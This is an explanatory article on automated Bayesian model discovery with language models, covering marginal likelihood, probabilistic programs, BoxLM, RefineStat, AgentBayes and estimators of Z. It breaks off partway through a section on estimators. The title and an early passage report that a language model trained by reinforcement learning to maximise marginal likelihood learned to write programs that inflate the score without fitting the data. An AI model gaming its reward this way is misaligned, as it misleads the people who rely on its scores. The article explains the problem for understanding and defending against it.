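# Automated Bayesian model discovery with language models: how models are written, scored and selected, and how the score can be gamed

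## Bayesian models, probabilistic programs and the marginal likelihood

Automated Bayesian model discovery uses software to find a statistical model for a dataset, which normally takes a statistician and someone who knows the subject. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024), a language model wrote candidate models as short programs. General-purpose software fitted each program to the data, and a score determined which programs went into the next prompt as examples to build on. Such systems usually score a model by its marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the data before its parameters are fitted, but some use predictive accuracy on held-out data instead.

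Either way, the score comes from running the candidate program, so a program can be written to inflate it. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a language model to maximise the marginal likelihood of the programs it wrote. Within a few training steps, some of its programs raised the score without fitting the data any better.

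### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian model has unknown quantities, or parameters, usually written θ. The *prior*, p(θ), is a probability distribution over θ that takes no account of the data. The *likelihood*, p(data | θ), is the probability of the data for each value that θ might have. Bayes' rule turns the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over θ once the data are in:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data)

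To predict something new, one averages the model's predictions over the whole posterior instead of picking a single best θ. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*:

p(new | data) = ∫ p(new | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence, and Z is its usual symbol:

Z = p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data given θ, averaged over every possible θ with the prior as the weights. The formula involves no fitting.

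Within a single model, Z is only the constant that makes the posterior integrate to 1, but it matters when comparing models. A model's probability given the data is proportional to its prior probability times its Z (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020, *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*). The *Bayes factor*, the ratio of two models' Z values, is the factor by which the data change the odds between them.

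### Three coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, which we can write as 1, 1, 0. Here are two models of it.

In the first model, the coin is fair. The model has no unknowns to average over, so Z = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The second model leaves the coin's bias open. Let θ be the probability of heads, with a uniform prior: every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. For a given θ the flips have probability θ × θ × (1 − θ), so

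Z = ∫ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The data favor the fair coin by a Bayes factor of 1.5. Someone who thought the two models equally likely beforehand should now give the fair coin a probability of 3/5. People normally work with the logarithm of Z, in units called nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability). The fair coin scores −2.08 nats and the other model −2.48.

If the flips had been 1, 1, 1, the fair coin would still score 1/8, but the other model would score ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/4. The Bayes factor would then be 2 in favour of the unknown bias. Neither result is strong evidence, as expected after three flips.

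The uniform-prior model has a lower Z than the fair coin for 1, 1, 0, even though it includes coins that fit these flips better. A coin with bias 2/3, for example, gives them a probability of 4/27, compared with the fair coin's 1/8. But Z averages over all the biases in the model, and those near 0 and near 1 make 1, 1, 0 very unlikely, which lowers the average. An average can't exceed its largest term, here 4/27, so no prior on the bias can give these flips a higher Z. Llorente and colleagues give the general result that, under any prior, Z lies between the smallest and largest values of the likelihood.

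In the same example, the posterior density after 1, 1, 0 is 12θ²(1 − θ), which is the likelihood divided by 1/12. The posterior mean is 3/5, so the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is 3/5.

Now consider every sequence that three flips could have produced. There are eight, and Z depends only on the number of heads:

| Heads | Number of sequences | Z of each, fair coin | Z of each, uniform prior |
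| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Sum over all sequences | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 1 when you multiply each row's probability by its number of sequences. For the uniform prior that is 1/4 + 3/12 + 3/12 + 1/4. The two scores are comparable because each model has one unit of probability to spread over the eight sequences, so it can score higher on some only by scoring lower on others. The uniform-prior model puts twice as much probability as the fair coin on each of the two unmixed sequences and a third less on each of the six mixed ones. A model whose column added up to 2 could beat both of them on every sequence, so its score would not be comparable with theirs.

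We call this sum the *total data mass*, M. With continuous data, the sum becomes an integral and Z becomes a density, which can be larger than 1 for a particular dataset, but M must still be 1. Karwowski and colleagues used this same coin setting, with three binary data points, because they could check M by going through all eight possible datasets. The coin with a uniform prior is their example of an honest program, with M = 1.

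### Models as programs

A *probabilistic program* is code that states a statistical model: which quantities are random, how they are distributed, and which of them someone observed. A *probabilistic programming language* (PPL), such as Stan or PyMC, can run general inference on any model written in it. In PyMC, which is a Python library, the uniform-prior coin looks like this:

```python
import pymc as pm

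flips = [1, 1, 0]

with pm.Model() as coin:
    bias = pm.Uniform("bias", lower=0, upper=1)
    pm.Bernoulli("flip", p=bias, observed=flips)
```

The `pm.Uniform` line is the prior. The `pm.Bernoulli` line is the likelihood, and its `observed` argument attaches the data. (A Bernoulli distribution is a single yes-or-no outcome with a given probability.)

A PPL adds three operations to ordinary programming, and Karwowski and colleagues describe them in terms of a running total, the log score, that builds up as the program runs:

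- **Sample** draws a value for an unknown quantity from a distribution. The `pm.Uniform` line does this.
- **Observe** takes a distribution and a data value, and adds the log probability of that value to the score. The `pm.Bernoulli` line does this three times, once for each flip.
- **Score** adds an arbitrary number to the total. In PyMC the command is `pm.Potential`, and in Stan it is `target +=`.

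It helps to follow one run of the coin program. Say the sample step draws a bias of 0.6. The observe step then adds log 0.6 twice and log 0.4 once, so the run ends with a score of log 0.144. Another run might draw 0.1 and end at log 0.009. Undo the logarithms, average over a very large number of runs, and the answer approaches 1/12. That is Z again: the prior supplies the draws, and the score of each run is the log likelihood. (For models with many unknowns this naive average is far too noisy, and practical estimators of Z are more elaborate.)

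The third operation, score, accepts any number, whereas sampling and observing both use probability distributions. It has legitimate uses, such as encoding an unusual prior or expert knowledge. But the added number need not be the log of a probability, so a program that contains a score operation may have a total data mass other than 1.

Many programming languages can generate random numbers. According to van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, these languages lack a construct for conditioning on observations and the machinery to carry out the conditioning. The machinery is the hard part. Van de Meent and colleagues also work through the coin example by hand, for a single flip and a more general family of priors, and they point out that the algebra works only because the prior and likelihood happen to fit together. In general, nobody can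 solve the integral for Z on paper. A Bayesian analysis used to mean designing a model, painstakingly writing an inference algorithm for that particular model, finding the model inadequate, and starting over. With a PPL, the user writes the model and the language handles the inference.

This also widens the range of models that are practical to write. One of van de Meent and colleagues' examples is a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning the program on a particular image gives a posterior distribution over the strings that could have produced it. For one noisy image, the posterior reflected uncertainty between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY". The model would be very hard to write as an equation, but as a program it is an ordinary image generator with some random choices in it.

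Separating the model from the inference algorithm suits language models, because they write Python well and a correct sampler for a new model is much harder to write than the model itself. In Li and colleagues' system, the language model wrote the PyMC program, and PyMC chose the inference algorithm without further instructions.

### Four more terms

By default, PyMC and Stan use *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a family of algorithms that take a random walk through the values of θ. The steps are designed so that, in the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC needs only the product of prior and likelihood at each point, not Z, so a PPL can routinely fit a model without computing its Z.

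The *held-out log predictive density* is the average log probability (or log density) that a fitted model assigns to data points not used to fit it. Many papers report its negative, the NLPD, for which lower is better.

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* (LOO) predicts each data point from a posterior based on all the others and adds up the log probabilities, so it needs no separate test set (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*). For the flips 1, 1, 0, the uniform-prior model gives the left-out points probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a total of log 1/16, compared with log 1/8 for the fair coin.

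*Reinforcement learning* trains a language model by having it produce many outputs, giving each a numerical reward, and adjusting the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, each output was a PyMC program and the reward was an estimate of the program's log Z.

### Why automate, and what came before language models

Software has long been able to fit a model that someone has already chosen, but choosing the model still takes a lot of expert work. Li and colleagues give the example of blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, where a better model could improve insulin dosing. The modeller has to know the physiological models developed under idealised laboratory conditions and how to adapt them to real measurements with noise and gaps. Clinicians then have to check that the model is consistent with human physiology. Most projects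 cannot go through many rounds of this, and people who try only a few model structures may miss something important in their data. In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019) cite this risk as a reason to automate the choice.

The best-known early attempt is the Automatic Statistician, which dealt with regression, especially on time series. Its first version, described in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013), used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process has a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, and the kernel determines whether typical functions are, for example, smooth, periodic or straight. Duvenaud and colleagues built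 kernels by adding and multiplying four base kernels. Adding a linear and a periodic kernel, for instance, gives a trend with a repeating pattern on top, while multiplying a periodic kernel by a smooth one gives a repeating pattern that slowly changes shape.

The search was greedy. It started with the base kernels and took the one with the best score. It then tried every way of adding a base kernel to some part of that kernel, multiplying some part by a base kernel, or swapping one base kernel for another, and repeated the process with the new best. The score was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which approximates the marginal likelihood by taking the fit at the best parameter values and subtracting a penalty for each parameter. On the Mauna Loa record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the search found a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations, the same components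 that human experts had chosen. On synthetic data with little noise, it recovered all the relevant structure in every test but one.

The approach depends on people to notice when the language lacks an operator, as annual solar irradiance data from 1610 to 2011 show. The data contain a roughly 11-year cycle and a flat stretch between 1645 and 1715, when sunspots were extremely rare. The 2013 language had no compact expression for a pattern that stops and later resumes, so the search could not find one. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) added an operator for changepoints in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*. The new version produced a report in English that described a constant from 1643 until 1716 and a 10.8-year cycle before and after. It also matched or beat existing methods at extrapolating 13 real time series.

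Saad and colleagues used a similar language of kernels (and built a second language for tables of data), but their search returns a collection of plausible models instead of a single best one. They put a prior on the programs themselves, through a grammar whose rules each have a probability, and used MCMC to draw whole programs from the posterior. For monthly airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960, they drew 60 programs. Of these, 95% contained a linear trend, 95% a periodic component and 22% a changepoint. One can read these percentages as rough probabilities that the data have each feature.

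Saad and colleagues also stated the property from the coin table as a formal condition on the language. For every program the language can express, the likelihood must sum or integrate to 1 over all possible datasets. The Automatic Statistician satisfies the same condition implicitly, because sums and products of valid kernels are valid kernels, and a Gaussian process with any valid kernel gives a proper probability density for the data. In both systems, the search could pick a poor model, but it could not build something that wasn't a probability model.

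That safety required a great deal of expert work on each language and each search procedure. Li and colleagues object that this approach also distorted the choice of models, because the designers picked families that combine conveniently over those that suit the problem. Their system dropped the hand-built grammar and let a language model write programs in PyMC, which can express almost any model. However, PyMC was designed for people who want their models to be right, and it will run a program whether or not the program's total data mass is 1.

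## How a language model proposes and revises a statistical model

Li and colleagues named their system BoxLM after Box's loop, in which a statistician builds a model, compares it with the data and uses the mismatch to build a better one. In BoxLM, a language model is both the proposer, writing candidate programs, and the critic, reviewing how well they fitted the data and writing advice for the next attempt. The 2024 experiments used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and is several generations behind the language models of 2026.

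### One round of BoxLM

In the experiments on real data, a run had three rounds, and each round had the same steps:

1. The proposer's prompt holds the data (as text, a plot or both), a description of the dataset and its columns, the three best programs from the previous round, and the critic's advice. The user can add an existing expert model as a starting point.
2. The language model writes eight programs. The prompt tells it to describe the data first, sketch an approach, state the hypotheses it wants to try, and then write PyMC code with comments that refer back to those hypotheses.
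3. PyMC fits each program, and the system computes a score, which was LOO in these experiments.
4. For each fitted model, the system computes the mean and variance of the posterior predictive distribution at every data point.
5. The critic's prompt holds the twelve best programs so far, their scores, those means and variances, and the data. The critic's written summary goes into the next round's prompt.

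The first round has no examples or advice. The language model's weights never change during a run, so one round influences the next only through three example programs and the critic's written advice. The examples come only from the latest round, so a good program from round one is gone from the proposer's prompt by round three unless the critic's advice describes it. Scores still rose from round to round on average, though not in every run.

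PyMC could run inference on 78% of the proposed programs when the prompt gave the data as text and on 70% when it gave only plots, so many programs never got a score.

The comparison in step 4 is crude because means and variances show where a curve misses the data but not, for example, whether the errors are skewed. Li and colleagues considered these statistics enough because all their datasets were one-dimensional. In later systems, the critic writes its own tests.

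### Kernels for six time series

The first experiment restricted BoxLM to a language of Gaussian-process kernels like the Automatic Statistician's. The language model received a plot of the series, proposed a kernel, and then added, multiplied or swapped base kernels as the older greedy search had done. Each run tried only six kernels, in two rounds of three, while the greedy search ran to a depth of 10. In a second version, BoxLM had eight base kernels instead of four, and three rounds of eight proposals.

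These are the mean absolute errors on held-out data, averaged over three runs (lower is better):

| Series | BoxLM, 4 base kernels | BoxLM, 8 base kernels | Greedy search | Spectral mixture kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air passengers | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Beer | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Heart | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Milk | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Wine | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
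| Wool | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

With six guesses, BoxLM did better than the greedy search on three series, tied on one and did worse on two. But the last column shows results for a single flexible kernel, which needs no search over structures and matched or beat the four-kernel BoxLM on every series except wine. So the language model searched efficiently, but in a space that wasn't the best one for prediction. The advantage of the composed kernels is that people can read them. For the airline data, the larger version of BoxLM multiplied a periodic kernel by a linear one, which describes seasonal swings that grow over time.

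### Four datasets with expert models

The main experiment dropped the kernel language and let BoxLM write any PyMC program. Li and colleagues took four datasets from PosteriorDB, a public collection that pairs data with expert-written Stan programs:

- *Eight schools*: the effect of a coaching programme on SAT scores at eight schools, with a standard error for each.
- *Dugongs*: the ages and lengths of 27 sea cows.
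- *Surgical*: deaths after heart surgery on babies in 12 hospitals.
- *Peregrine*: 40 yearly counts of falcons in the French Jura.

All four are standard teaching examples and may have been in GPT-4V's training data. Li and colleagues therefore made a simulated version of each, usually by drawing new observations from the expert's program. They then ran BoxLM on the simulated data a second time without labels, after deleting the description, renaming the columns to things like x₀ and y, and making the axis labels uninformative. The runs without labels are the stricter test because the simulated data rules out recall of the original observations, but a prompt that mentions sea cows and their ages could still lead GPT-4V to recall the textbook model.

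The scores are LOO totals in nats, and higher is better. (The dugong scores can be positive because they are log densities.)

| Dataset | Expert, real data | BoxLM, real data | Expert, simulated | BoxLM, simulated | BoxLM, simulated, no labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight schools | −30.70 | −30.42 | −18.09 | −18.31 | −16.36 |
| Dugongs | 22.52 | 23.40 | 50.04 | 57.40 | 55.24 |
| Surgical | −40.29 | −38.03 | −39.80 | −38.38 | −63.72 |
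| Peregrine | −142.19 | −173.11 | −130.48 | −179.06 | −136.39 |

Li and colleagues counted a difference only if it exceeded four standard errors. By that rule, BoxLM was on par with the experts in 9 of the 12 comparisons. It lost two comparisons on the peregrine data with labels and one on the surgical data without labels. The rule is lenient, since it counts a shortfall of six nats on the peregrine data without labels as a match. However, the expert programs are very hard to beat on simulated data, because they generated it.

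### When the description helps and when it misleads

The peregrine population began with a steep fall. Rushing Lab's *poisson glm*, a teaching exercise on falcons in the same region and years, lists 45 pairs in 1965 and 18 in 1969. With the description in its prompt, BoxLM modelled the counts by logistic growth, the textbook curve for a population that grows until it reaches the limit its environment can support:

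P(t) = K / (1 + ((K − P₀)/P₀) e^(−rt))

P₀ is the starting population, K the limit and r the growth rate. If r is positive, the curve rises towards K when it starts below K and falls towards K when it starts above. If r is negative, the curve still moves in only one direction, so no choice of parameters makes it fall and then recover. On the real counts, this model scored −173.11 and the expert's scored −142.19. Averaged over the 40 counts, the gap means the expert's model gave a typical left-out count about 2.2 times as much probability.

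The label-free run used simulated counts, so it should be compared with the labelled run on the same counts, which scored −179.06. Without labels, BoxLM chose a quartic polynomial, a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴, and scored −136.39. A quartic can turn up to three times, so it can fit a fall and a recovery. But it represents no ecological mechanism, and a few years past the end of the data it would rise or fall steeply. LOO hardly penalises this, because nearly every left-out year has neighbours on both sides.

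On the surgical data, by contrast, removing the labels lowered the score from −38.38 to −63.72, or about two nats per hospital. With labels, BoxLM used a beta-binomial model, in which each hospital has its own death rate and the rates come from a common distribution. Models with such a distribution over groups are called *hierarchical*, and they use data from the other hospitals to improve the estimate for a hospital with few operations. Without labels, BoxLM had only a column x₀ and a column y, and it treated the problem as a regression of y on x₀. The labels show that y counts some of the cases in x₀, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

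In both cases, the description affected which family of models the language model tried, and the search then stayed in that family. The description worked like an implicit prior over model structures. The peregrine result is more worrying, because the critic's prompt included the fitted means and the actual counts, and BoxLM still ended up with a curve that can't switch between rising and falling. Perhaps the domain knowledge was too generic. Ecologists link the falcons' crash to pesticides, and a growth model with a temporary extra death rate could have fit the decline.

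The other two datasets were less sensitive. For eight schools, BoxLM found a hierarchical model even without labels. For the dugongs, it used the von Bertalanffy curve, a standard model of animal growth, when it had labels, and a polynomial in the logarithm of age when it didn't. Both fitted well. (In the labelled version it also took the range of a prior from the observed lengths, a habit that matters a great deal when the score is the marginal likelihood.)

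The evidence for the label effect is one score per condition, but Li and colleagues repeated all twelve comparisons with a different critic, which kept a running list of hypotheses and edited it each round. Removing labels again improved the peregrine score, from −177.15 to −127.32, and worsened the surgical score, from −38.45 to −58.72. This time it also worsened the dugong score, from 57.4 to 26.68. The direction of the effect therefore looks real for peregrine and surgical, while the dugong result depends on the run or the critic. The description isn't decisive either, since a run on the real peregrine counts that gave GPT-4V only plots reached −143.45, about level with the expert.

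### Improving a predator-prey model

The third experiment started from a known model, the Lotka–Volterra equations for prey b and predators c:

db/dt = αb − βbc

dc/dt = −γc + δbc

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe prey that multiply and predators that eat them and die off without food. Li and colleagues simulated data from a version whose last term was δbc^0.95 instead of δbc, and asked BoxLM to improve on the standard equations. Bayesian inference is difficult for such models, so the programs were ordinary differential equations that the system fitted by gradient descent, without computing a posterior or marginal likelihood.

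One version of BoxLM started from the standard equations. The other two started from equations with a small neural network as a correction term, and one of these also had an instruction that the result should make sense to an ecologist. All three predicted held-out data better than the standard equations, a pure neural network model and a hybrid of the two.

When the prompt included the instruction about the ecologist, one proposal used the neural network to modify the time a predator spends handling each prey animal, a quantity ecologists already work with. Without that instruction, BoxLM just rescaled the network's corrections until they fitted. The instruction used one sentence of English to express a constraint that would be hard to write as a formula.

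The version that started from the standard equations produced this:

db/dt = αb(1 − b/κ) − βbc/(1 + ψb)

dc/dt = −γc + δbc − εc²

The comments in the program describe κ as the limit on the prey population and ψ as saturation of the predators' appetite. The true change in the simulation was an exponent of 0.95, and the simulation included neither of these effects nor the crowding term εc². The program forecasts well and its explanation is familiar to ecologists, but these three terms don't describe how the data arose.

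### RefineStat: small models with strict checks

BoxLM depended on a large commercial language model. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) used open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which a research group can run on its own machines. Without help, these models produced a program that ran in only about one attempt in ten. Typical errors were naming an argument `sd` instead of `sigma`, the name current PyMC uses, or calling a distribution that doesn't exist, such as `ExtNormal`.

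RefineStat checks each statement as the language model writes it. The statement must parse, use an existing distribution with arguments it accepts, refer only to variables already defined, keep parameters in their allowed range, and have the right data types. If a check fails, the system has the language model write that piece again. With these checks, between 45% and 50% of programs ran, compared with 21% for a tool that enforces only Python's grammar. Removing the check on argument names lowered the rate the most, from 50% to 35.5%.

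A program that runs may still give nonsense if the sampler hasn't explored the posterior properly. RefineStat therefore applies seven pass-or-fail diagnostics after fitting:

- Independent runs of the sampler agree with each other. The statistic for this is R̂, which is 1 for perfect agreement and may not exceed 1.05.
- The samples are worth at least 400 independent ones in the centre of the posterior, and at least 100 in the tails (two checks).
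- The sampler reports no *divergences*, which are numerical failures in difficult regions.
- The sampler moves freely between regions of high and low probability.
- The shortcut used to compute LOO is trustworthy for at least 80% of the data points.
- The LOO score is finite.

RefineStat accepts a program that gets at least five passes. If a program gets fewer, RefineStat keeps the prior and has the language model rewrite the likelihood. After two such attempts, the language model rewrites the prior instead. RefineStat has no critic and gives no written advice, so the language model samples again without any information about what went wrong. The search stops at four acceptable programs or 100 attempts and returns the one with the best LOO score.

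Kanda and colleagues compared RefineStat, running a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with the expert programs and with OpenAI's o3, a much larger model. Without RefineStat, the DeepSeek model had failed to produce a single valid program for any of the five datasets. The scores are again LOO, averaged over five runs for RefineStat:

| Dataset | Expert | RefineStat, 7B model | OpenAI o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
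| Eight schools | −30.70 | −30.68 | −30.74 |
| Dugongs | 22.43 | 8.35 | 22.83 |
| Peregrine | −112.60 | −114.29 | −133.29 |
| Surgical | −39.73 | −46.51 | −38.73 |
| Simulated Gaussian process | −26.53 | −23.39 | −34.95 |

The small model did better than o3 on two datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. Kanda and colleagues also report a large win over BoxLM on peregrine, −114.29 against −173.11. But the expert score on their peregrine data is −112.60, while Li and colleagues reported an expert score of −142.19. The two teams evidently didn't score the same thing, so the comparison with BoxLM isn't valid.

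RefineStat describes the dugong result as slightly lower, which understates a gap of 14 nats on 27 animals. With RefineStat, the programs from all four small language models tried on the dugongs ended between 8.07 and 8.42 and passed all seven diagnostics. This points to a limit of the method: the diagnostics detect bad sampling, but a statistical model that is too simple samples well, so nothing triggers a rewrite. The search stops early, here with four similar, mediocre programs. BoxLM's critic at least compares predictions with data.

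The diagnostics do catch a different problem, which is failed sampling. For the simulated Gaussian process, a program that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote without RefineStat scored −21.61, better than the expert's. But its R̂ was 4.13 and it had 1,634 divergences, so the samples didn't represent the posterior and its score was meaningless. A system that ranked programs by LOO alone would have picked this one.

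None of the checks looks at whether the program is a sensible model of the data, as one of Kanda and colleagues' own examples shows. They present three programs for the same dataset to illustrate how rewriting can change a model's structure. The first predicts a count C from the year. The second has

mean = (α + β·year + γ·year²)·C + σ·N

as its prediction for C, with σ also as the standard deviation. The outcome is on both sides. Set α to 1, β and γ to 0 and σ close to 0, and the program "predicts" every count perfectly. The third program predicts N, a different column, so its score isn't comparable with the first one's. All three are valid PyMC.

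Kanda and colleagues also tested the Llama model for memorisation. Removing names and descriptions barely changed the scores for eight schools, surgical and peregrine, but the dugong score fell from 8.42 to −0.17. They then kept the descriptions and rewrote the numbers in exponential notation, so that 328 became 3.28e2. The data were the same, but the peregrine score improved from −173.00 to −132.88 and the surgical score worsened from −46.73 to −65.22. They conclude that the variants perform comparably, which is true of the diagnostics but hard to reconcile with these scores. With a small language model, the format of the numbers can matter as much as the labels did for BoxLM, and single-run comparisons of prompts deserve some caution.

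Larger models no longer need this much help to write working code. In a follow-up test in *LLM-based Efficient Exploration for Probabilistic Program Synthesis with RefineStat*, Kanda (2026) gave the same prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, with one attempt per program and no feedback. The programs ran, sampled reliably and scored close to the expert models on every benchmark. The remaining reasons to use RefineStat are cost, privacy and control.

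### Agents that explore the data

Once a language model can write a competent program in one attempt, other tasks, such as noticing what is odd about the data, are harder than writing the program. BoxLM is poorly suited to this on large datasets because its critic's prompt includes the whole dataset and a predicted mean and variance for every point. With thousands of observations, the prompt is too long for the model.

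*AgentBayes*, by Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, splits the work between two agents. The *Interactor* has a Python session that holds the raw data and, after the first round, the fitted models and their posterior samples. It writes its own analyses, looks at the resulting plots, and sends a short report to the *Modeler*. The Modeler turns the report into several different Stan programs, repairs those that fail to compile, and fits them. The data stay in the Python session, so the length of the report doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

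They compared AgentBayes with the expert programs and with their own reimplementation of BoxLM, by LOO. The table gives each system's lead over the expert in nats, so a negative number means that the expert did better:

| Dataset | AgentBayes | BoxLM, reimplemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight schools | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| Dugongs | +2.38 | +0.90 |
| Surgical | +1.80 | +1.32 |
| Peregrine | −6.04 | −10.40 |
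| Radon (12,573 measurements) | +734.09 | data too large for the prompt |

On the small datasets, the differences from the expert are a few nats at most, except on peregrine, where AgentBayes is still six nats behind. The radon result of 734 nats is a total over 12,573 measurements, so it comes to about 6% more probability for each.

The radon result comes from how the two programs treat the floor on which the radon was measured. The data record this floor as 0 for the basement and up to 3, but about 2% of the rows have a 9. The expert program treats the floor as a number, so it handles those rows as if the measurements were taken on the ninth floor. The Interactor flagged the 9 as a probable code for something else, and the Modeler gave each floor value its own coefficient.

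The Interactor also found that uranium levels, which should be constant within a county, varied within 73 of 386 counties. The Modeler split the uranium effect into between-county and within-county parts, and their slopes had opposite signs. Farhang and colleagues later traced the within-county variation to PosteriorDB, which had identified counties by name and so merged counties in different states that share a name, such as Franklin. This affected 28.2% of the observations.

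AgentBayes built a model that absorbs the error without discovering the mix-up. A person who knew the cause would have separated the counties and refitted the model. An agent that finds such a symptom is still useful, particularly in a benchmark dataset that people had used without noticing the problem.

Farhang and colleagues attribute the radon improvement to these discoveries, but their ablation suggests that the discoveries explain only part of it. Without the Interactor, the system found neither problem and still scored 448 nats above the expert. The Interactor accounts for the other 286 nats. Removing it also lowered the score by 173 nats on a dataset of smell receptors in fly larvae and by 1,242 nats on a dataset of fly wingbeats.

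They also report that AgentBayes explains far more of the variation in these three datasets than two systems that search for a single equation. For the wingbeats, for example, it explains 95%, compared with 76% and 70% for the other two. The LOO comparisons are better evidence, because these percentages were measured on the data used to fit the models, which gives an advantage to a model with separate effects for each fly and each trial.

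### Writing the sampler as well

All these systems leave inference to PyMC or Stan, so they can propose only models that those languages handle. Stan, for instance, has limited support for discrete unknowns. In *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026), the user chooses a model and describes it in ordinary language, and a coding agent writes an MCMC sampler for it in C++.

Before it writes any code, the agent asks the user about anything the description doesn't specify, such as priors, and shows them the full model for approval. It then divides the unknowns into blocks and assigns each block to a ready-made sampling algorithm, so it doesn't have to write the difficult algorithms itself. The sampler has to compile, pass more than twenty checks for common mistakes, and behave properly on simulated data. If it fails, the agent revises the code, up to five times by default.

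Zou and colleagues tried this on 136 models with Claude Opus 4.7 and got a sampler that passed within five attempts for every model. For the 133 models that already had an implementation, they compared the new sampler with the existing one on 100 simulated datasets per model. The samples agreed closely (a median R̂ of at most 1.01) for all but one model, a hard network-learning problem.

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues generated 80 samplers for 16 of the models with the checks on, and all 80 passed. When they ran only the compilation check during generation and applied the others afterwards, 43 of 80 samplers passed the review for common mistakes, and only 28 also passed the test on simulated data. Without the other checks during generation, the 2026 language model that wrote good PyMC programs in a single attempt still made frequent errors when it had to write the inference code.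 Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can get past the checks, and recommend confirming important results in an established PPL.

Even if the sampler is sound, other systems may be unable to score the model. In Zou and colleagues' worked example, a regression with variable selection, the agent recommends the prior p(σ) ∝ 1/σ for the noise level, and the user accepts. This prior is *improper*, meaning its total mass is infinite. MCMC can still draw from the posterior, as it does in the example, but the model has no well-defined marginal likelihood.

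## Estimating the marginal likelihood of a machine-written program

Even when the prior is proper, Z is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the parameters. A grid of 100 values per parameter needs 100 likelihood evaluations for one parameter and 10²⁰ for ten. The posterior usually occupies a tiny part of the parameter space.

A discovery system has to score hundreds of programs whose structure nobody knows in advance, so it needs an estimator that works unattended, whereas a statistician with a single model can pick a method that suits it. Every available estimator fails on some kinds of model, and the resulting errors affect which program the system selects.

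### Twenty coin flips

It helps to have a case with a known answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 14 times in 20 flips, and its bias θ has a uniform prior. Then

Z = ∫ θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶ dθ = 14! × 6! / 21! ≈ 1.23 × 10⁻⁶

and log Z is −13.61. This is the probability of one particular sequence of flips. If the data are only the count of heads, Z is 1/21 and log Z is −3.04, because 38,760 different sequences contain 14 heads. The two scores describe the same coin and the same prior, so a system must make sure that all its programs score the data in the same form.

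*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) used these 20 flips as a test problem. In its system, a language model writes about a thousand Stan programs from a plain-language description, and the estimated Z of each program determines its weight in the final answer.

### Averaging over the prior or the posterior

The simplest estimator is the average over prior draws from the earlier coin program:

Z ≈ (1/N) Σ p(data | θᵢ), with θᵢ from the prior

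This works well for the 20 flips, where 1,000 draws give a typical error of about 4%, or 0.04 nats. With ten coins, each with its own unknown bias and 14 heads in 20 flips, the same accuracy needs more than 20 million draws, because a draw contributes much to the estimate only if all ten biases are plausible at once. With fewer draws, most runs miss the region that contributes most to the marginal likelihood, so they underestimate it.

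MCMC draws are already in the important region, which makes it tempting to reuse them. The *harmonic mean estimator* does this:

Z ≈ 1 / [(1/N) Σ 1/p(data | θᵢ)], with θᵢ from the posterior

The harmonic mean estimator converges to the right answer in theory, but Llorente and colleagues warn that its variance is often high and can be infinite. The variance is infinite even for the 20 flips, because the term 1/(θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶) grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. Posterior draws almost never land there, so a typical run misses the largest terms and overestimates Z. The statistician Radford Neal called the estimator the worst Monte Carlo method ever. It is especially unsuitable for an automated search, because the search keeps whatever scores highest.

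### Laplace and BIC

The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on its peak. It needs an optimiser to find the peak θ̂ and the curvature there, which gives a covariance matrix Σ. For d parameters,

log Z ≈ log p(data | θ̂) + log p(θ̂) + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ|

In the coin example, the peak is at 0.7, where the log likelihood is −12.22. The curvature gives a standard deviation of 0.102, and the last two terms add up to −1.36. The estimate is −13.58, which is 0.03 nats too high.

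BIC, which the Automatic Statistician used, is cruder. In the form that approximates log Z, with n data points, it is

log Z ≈ log p(data | θ̂) − (d/2) log n

where θ̂ is now the value with the highest likelihood. For the coin this gives −12.22 − ½ log 20 = −13.72. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, so BIC would give −13.72 for any prior on the bias.

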